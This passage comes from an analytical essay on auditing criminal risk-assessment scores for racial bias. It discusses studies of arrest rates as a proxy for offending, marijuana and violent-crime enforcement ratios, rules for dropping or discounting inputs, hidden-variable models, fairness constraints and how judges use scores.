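The reply is not decisive, because a higher ω doesn't always help. Suppose instead that 80% of the low-arrest group have 1 arrest and 20% have 2, while the high-arrest group has the reverse proportions. The arrest rate is again 10% in both. Matching on recorded arrests would leave no difference between the groups. Matching on semi-synthetic records puts most of both groups in the bin for 10–19 offences, where they average about 1.2 and 1.8 arrests with ω = 1, the same as before matching. With ω = 10, the averages are still about 1.2 and 1.7.

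Black defendants in Harris County seem to have more arrests per person. Zilka and colleagues estimated λ for the offences in the victim survey as the share of people with two or more arrests for the same offence. This share is higher for Black people than for White people of the same sex and age group in 19 of 20 comparisons. Heavier policing could have caused this, which is the study's main point, but the matching would leave a difference in arrests whatever the cause.

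The result for Hispanic people cannot replace the missing run, even though the study used equal arrest rates for most types of offence and found no rise. Hispanic men are rearrested about as often as White men, and Hispanic women somewhat less often, so there was little difference in arrests for the matching to preserve.

In the runs with multiplied arrest rates, doubling the Black rates raised the NCA gap by only 1.4 points, from 7.1 to 8.5. A larger increase would be likely if unequal enforcement accounted for nearly all of the gap, so this is another hint that it does not. The hint is not conclusive, because changing the rates also changes who is matched with whom. Going from double to triple, a proportionally smaller increase, added another 2.6 points.

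In the 2022 version, Zilka and colleagues estimated that Black people with low NCA scores had committed fewer offences than White people with the same scores, as the argument about enforcement predicts. At high scores, the results were mixed and depended strongly on ω, which they set to 1, 10 and 100. The 2023 tests use values of ω only up to 10 and report averages over all scores, so they do not show whether the gap persists among people with high scores, whom courts are most likely to detain.

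Zilka and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could set the same arrest rates for both groups, leave everything else unchanged and measure how much of the increase remains.

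## Auditing a risk instrument in the light of the study

Zilka and colleagues close their study with three recommendations. Designers should allow for differences in arrest rates, for example by giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest may vary widely between groups. Evaluators should test each instrument locally and examine how police enforce the law in different neighbourhoods. Both need better data. In the short term, this means local arrest rates. In the long term, it means studies that follow people for years and record their offences as well as their arrests.

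An auditor has to begin with the arrest rates, because the case for discounting or dropping an input depends on them.

### Arrest rates for drug offences

Five of the study's six authors had already calculated local figures for one drug, marijuana. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) uses the marijuana incidents that police in 2,083 counties reported to the FBI between 2017 and 2019. It divides each group's incidents, I, by an estimate of its marijuana use, C, to get an enforcement rate, E = I/C. The enforcement ratio is the Black rate divided by the White rate, and it is 1 if police record both groups' use equally often.

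The estimate of use combines national habits with local population figures:

C = 365 × Σ (chance of use on a given day × number of residents)

The sum runs over groups of residents of the same sex, age and poverty status. The chance of use comes from the national drug survey, and the number of residents comes from census data. The method therefore misses local differences in drug use. The ratio is still right if Black and White residents of a county both smoke twice as much as the survey predicts, but it is wrong by a factor of two if only one group does.

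Butcher and colleagues also ran the calculation using the days on which people bought marijuana in public places instead of the days on which they used it. The table shows how many counties had ratios above or below various values.

| Enforcement ratio (Black to White) | By days of use | By days of buying in public |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 734 | 173 |
| Above 2 | 1,494 | 574 |
| Above 1.25 | 1,660 | 994 |
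| Below 0.8 | 38 | 372 |

The second measure gives much smaller disparities because Black users buy marijuana more often and are more likely to buy it outdoors, where police can see the sale more easily. Among male users aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, Black men bought marijuana on 10 days a month and White men on 7. About 35% of the Black men bought it in public, compared with 20% of the White men.

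The days-of-buying figures are useful for judging whether police treat people in the same situation alike, but days of use are usually better for auditing a risk score. A score that is supposed to reflect offending should not be higher because someone buys in a park, so the auditor has to correct for the whole difference in enforcement, whatever its cause. The exception is an audit that counts each purchase as a separate offence, because people who often buy small amounts have then committed more offences.

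These rates also go out of date. Butcher and colleagues found that disparities had grown in most counties over the previous decade, and most of all in states that legalised marijuana. An average over 1992 to 2019, like the one in the Harris County study, does not show such a change.

### Arrest rates for violent offences

For violent offences, the disparity in arrest rates can be reversed. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. Police arrested White offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders for every type of offence.

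| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders in Tennessee is due to where they live. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders.

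If police everywhere else in Tennessee made arrests at the Nashville rate, regardless of race, the arrest rate would be 0.51 × 26% + 0.49 × 54%, or about 40%, for Black offenders and 0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 54%, or about 53%, for White offenders. The state's figures would show a 13-point gap even though no police force treated the two groups differently. The actual gap was 20 points.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between the two. Neither implies that Black offenders receive leniency in the ordinary sense, since most of their victims are also Black.

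At the rates in the table, police make one arrest for about every 5.3 recorded robberies by Black offenders and every 2.8 by White offenders. If an auditor matched Black and White people on robbery arrests, the Black people would on average have committed more robberies. Adding the robberies that led to no arrest would therefore reduce the racial gap in scores, whereas adding the drug offences that led to no arrest increases it.

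However, these are shares of the offences that police know about. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, and Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that reporting is generally higher when the victim is Black. This difference in reporting could cancel out the difference in arrests. If victims reported 50% of the violent offences by Black offenders and 37.5% of those by White offenders (invented figures), police would make an arrest for 21% of all offences in both groups. The victim survey that Zilka and colleagues used covers unreported crimes but gives no local rates. An auditor would do well to use both sources and check whether they agree.

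### Violent arrests as a test outcome

Some researchers therefore prefer to test instruments against arrests for violence only. They point out that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders, and that police have less discretion over arrests for serious assault than for possession.

This is a good argument for preferring violent arrests to arrests of any kind, which include many for drugs, but it does not show that violent arrests are an unbiased measure. Two groups can have the same average arrest rate even when rates differ greatly between cities and offences. An instrument trained on Tennessee's re-arrests would underestimate the risk of people who resemble typical offenders in Memphis, because police there solve a smaller share of assaults. It would also underestimate the risk of sex offenders, because few rapes lead to an arrest.

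Fogliato and colleagues tried to explain the racial differences with a statistical model that included the victim's characteristics, the use of weapons and the size of the police force. The estimated effect of the offender's race was small for assault, and its size and even its direction changed depending on which incidents they gave more weight. An auditor therefore can't apply one national correction for violent arrests everywhere. Testing each type of violent offence separately, police force by police force where the numbers allow, is safer, although violent re-arrests are rare enough that many counties will have too few to test.

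### Which inputs to keep

Once the auditor has arrest rates, they can ask whether each input helps to predict offending or only arrest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that more information can do harm when a model learns from arrests, though designers often assume it cannot.

Their main example is neighbourhood. Of two people with three arrests each, the one who lives where police patrol heavily has probably committed fewer offences and, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, is less likely to offend in future. But heavy patrols also make another arrest more likely, so a model trained on arrests will raise this person's score for living there when it ought to lower it.

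The general rule is to drop an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with arrest and with true offending have opposite signs. Dropping it lowers the model's average squared error in predicting offending. The proof covers linear models.

The rule is sufficient but not necessary. Let c be the input's weight in a linear model of arrest and b the weight it would have in a model of true offending, with the other inputs unchanged. Keeping the input makes its weight wrong by c − b, and dropping it makes the weight wrong by b. If c is positive, dropping the input is better whenever b is less than c/2. For example, if living in a heavily policed area adds 10 percentage points to the predicted chance of arrest but only 3 to the chance of offending, dropping that input is better even though both correlations are positive.

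Zilka and colleagues suggest discounting, and the same algebra shows when this is better than dropping the input. The ideal weight is b. Halving the weight from c to c/2 gives a smaller error than keeping the full weight or dropping the input if b lies between a quarter and three quarters of c. Discounting is therefore attractive when an offence helps predict future behaviour, but less than the arrest data imply, which seems likely for drug possession.

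Discounting possession arrests for everyone reduces how much any such arrest can raise a score. It cannot make one group's arrests comparable with another's, since two people with the same record will still have equal scores.

The difficulty with all of this is that nobody observes b. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues dealt with this by simulating offending for 25,918 people whom police in a large US county had arrested for felonies. They assumed that each person's chance of a further offence followed this formula:

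P(offence) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Z is 1 if the arrest took place in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The value of ρ (rho) sets how much more or less likely a person arrested in a heavily policed district is to offend than someone arrested elsewhere who is the same age and has the same number of past arrests. With ρ = −1, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 21% chance of offending if the current arrest was in a heavily policed district and a 43% chance if it was elsewhere.

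Zilka and colleagues then trained one model on real re-arrests with the district and one without it. The model without the district predicted the simulated offences better when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Whether an auditor should favour including the district therefore depends on the true value of ρ, which is unknown.

Better evidence comes from medicine, where Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on both the proxy and something close to the real outcome. They trained models to predict patients' medical costs and checked how well the models identified people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. A model with 128 inputs found more of them than one with 150 inputs that also included past costs and demographic details. So adding inputs can make a model worse at finding the right people outside simulations too, though this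 result doesn't show how often that happens in criminal justice.

None of the four instruments in the Harris County study uses neighbourhood. Past drug convictions are a more relevant candidate for removal, and whether to drop them may depend on what the court wants to predict. They probably do predict further drug use. If the court is concerned only with violence, they may have almost no predictive value, and the case for dropping them is much stronger.

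### Modelling the error directly

Instead of adjusting one input at a time, an auditor can build a model in which true offending is a hidden variable. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, applied this approach to the neighbourhood example. In simplified form, their model is:

offending = β × policing + random variation

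arrests = α × policing + γ × offending + random variation

In the model, α is the effect of heavier policing on arrests for the same behaviour, β is the difference in behaviour between neighbourhoods, and γ is how strongly offending leads to arrest. The model links a person's offending in two periods, so it can use past arrests to estimate future offending while accounting for where the person lives.

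Arrest data alone cannot determine all these values, because many arrests in a neighbourhood could reflect a high α or a high β. The user needs good prior estimates of β, γ and the spread of offending, and can then estimate the rest from the data. In simulations, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that such a model predicted offending better than one that left out the neighbourhood, though the test was favourable because they knew how the simulated data had been generated. Where prior knowledge is weak, they recommend trying a range of values and checking how much the predictions change.

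A hidden-variable model may also need a person's race to correct for unequal enforcement, and Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that this could break legal rules against treating people differently by race. Dropping or discounting an input avoids that problem and is probably more realistic for most auditors, who have rough arrest rates and no long-term data on offending. The hidden-variable model is still useful for finding which unknown quantity affects the answer most.

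### Reporting the results

An auditor who does not know the true arrest rates should report the score gap under several plausible sets of rates, and also under equal rates for all groups. The Harris County study did not include a run with equal rates.

The auditor should also vary drug and violent offences separately. Zilka and colleagues represented more uneven enforcement by multiplying all the Black arrest rates by the same number, but for robbery this could make enforcement more even. On the figures from the 16 states, doubling the Black arrest rate for robbery would bring it to 38%, about level with the White rate of 36%. A useful report would show what happens if police enforce drug laws more heavily against Black people and also solve fewer robberies by Black offenders, since both may be true of the same city.

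Few published results exist for comparison. Neil and Zanger-Tishler's 2024 review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most tests for racial bias in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that little research had tried to measure how much bias arrest records cause.

Secret scoring rules limit what an auditor can report. Matching is still possible, since it requires only people's scores and records, and a court could release both without names. Zilka and colleagues' statement that their analysis is impossible for instruments such as COMPAS is therefore slightly too strong. But without the rule, an auditor cannot recompute the scores with an input removed or discounted, or apply the instrument to people in another county.

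### Do fairness constraints cost accuracy?

A fairness constraint can reduce a racial gap by requiring a model's predictions to meet a condition, such as rating the same share of each group low-risk. Critics object that this makes predictions less accurate and puts the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the predictions become less accurate about re-arrest. If re-arrest is a biased measure of crime, they argue, a constraint may correct the bias without making predictions about crime less accurate.

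Zilka and colleagues tested constraints on their own models, using data about people with COMPAS scores. The table compares their results for 621 Black people under two models, one without a constraint and one that had to rate about the same share of Black people and other people low-risk.

| Rating and outcome | No constraint | Equal shares low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, rearrested | 155 | 12 |
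| High-risk, not rearrested | 63 | 2 |
| Low-risk, rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Low-risk, not rearrested | 296 | 357 |

The table is based on reading a "positive" prediction as low risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use "positive" for both low and high risk, but if it meant high risk here, the unconstrained model would have rated 65% of Black people and 87% of others high-risk, which contradicts the bias they describe.

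The constrained model rated about 98% of people in both groups low-risk, so it treats the groups equally because it hardly distinguishes one person from another. The number of correct predictions for Black people fell from 451 to 369.

Undetected crime can't offset this loss. If everyone whom police rearrested had reoffended, and some of the others had reoffended without being caught, the constrained model's shortfall of 82 correct predictions could shrink by four at most. The constraint mainly moved people from high-risk to low-risk, so any undetected offenders among them are further mistakes by that model. The shortfall would disappear only if about 40 of the 155 people in the first row were innocent of any new offence.

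The argument works better if the court wants to predict only violent crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest it should. Many people whom police rearrest have done nothing violent, so a low-risk rating may be right for them. But violent crime is rare enough that a model could achieve high accuracy by rating everyone low-risk, with or without a fairness constraint. That model would not help a judge decide whom to detain.

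Their second constraint, which required similar error rates for both groups, better supports their conclusion. Correct predictions for Black people fell only from 463 to 461. The number rated high-risk but not rearrested fell from 96 to 27, while the number rated low-risk but rearrested rose from 62 to 133. A constraint can therefore leave overall accuracy almost unchanged even when accuracy is measured by rearrest. Whether this change in errors is worthwhile depends on how a court weighs needless detention against further offences, so an auditor should report both kinds of error.

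Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. An auditor would again need arrest rates to tell which had happened. A constraint chosen without them may reduce the gap in ratings without bringing the ratings closer to people's actual offending.

### From scores to decisions

An average gap, such as the 0.36 of a point on the NCA, does not show how many people it affects. If a court imposes stricter release conditions only at scores of 4 or higher, the gap matters only for people it moves from 3 to 4, so an auditor should count those people.

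Judges may also ignore the scores. Researchers have to study this court by court, as Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) did for Travis County, Texas, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's account of Stevenson and Doleac's work, judges in Virginia at first changed their sentencing when they received risk scores but relied on them less over time. If they had followed the scores strictly, they would have sent far fewer people to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. In practice, defendants under 23 received sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older people with the same risk level.

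Judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of White defendants with the same score. Removing the racial gap from the scores would not have removed this difference, so an audit should compare decisions as well as scores. Comparing defendants with the same score may still understate the disparity. If Black people's scores are too high for their actual offending, a Black defendant is less likely to offend than a White defendant with the same score, and equal sentences would already be harsher on the Black defendant.
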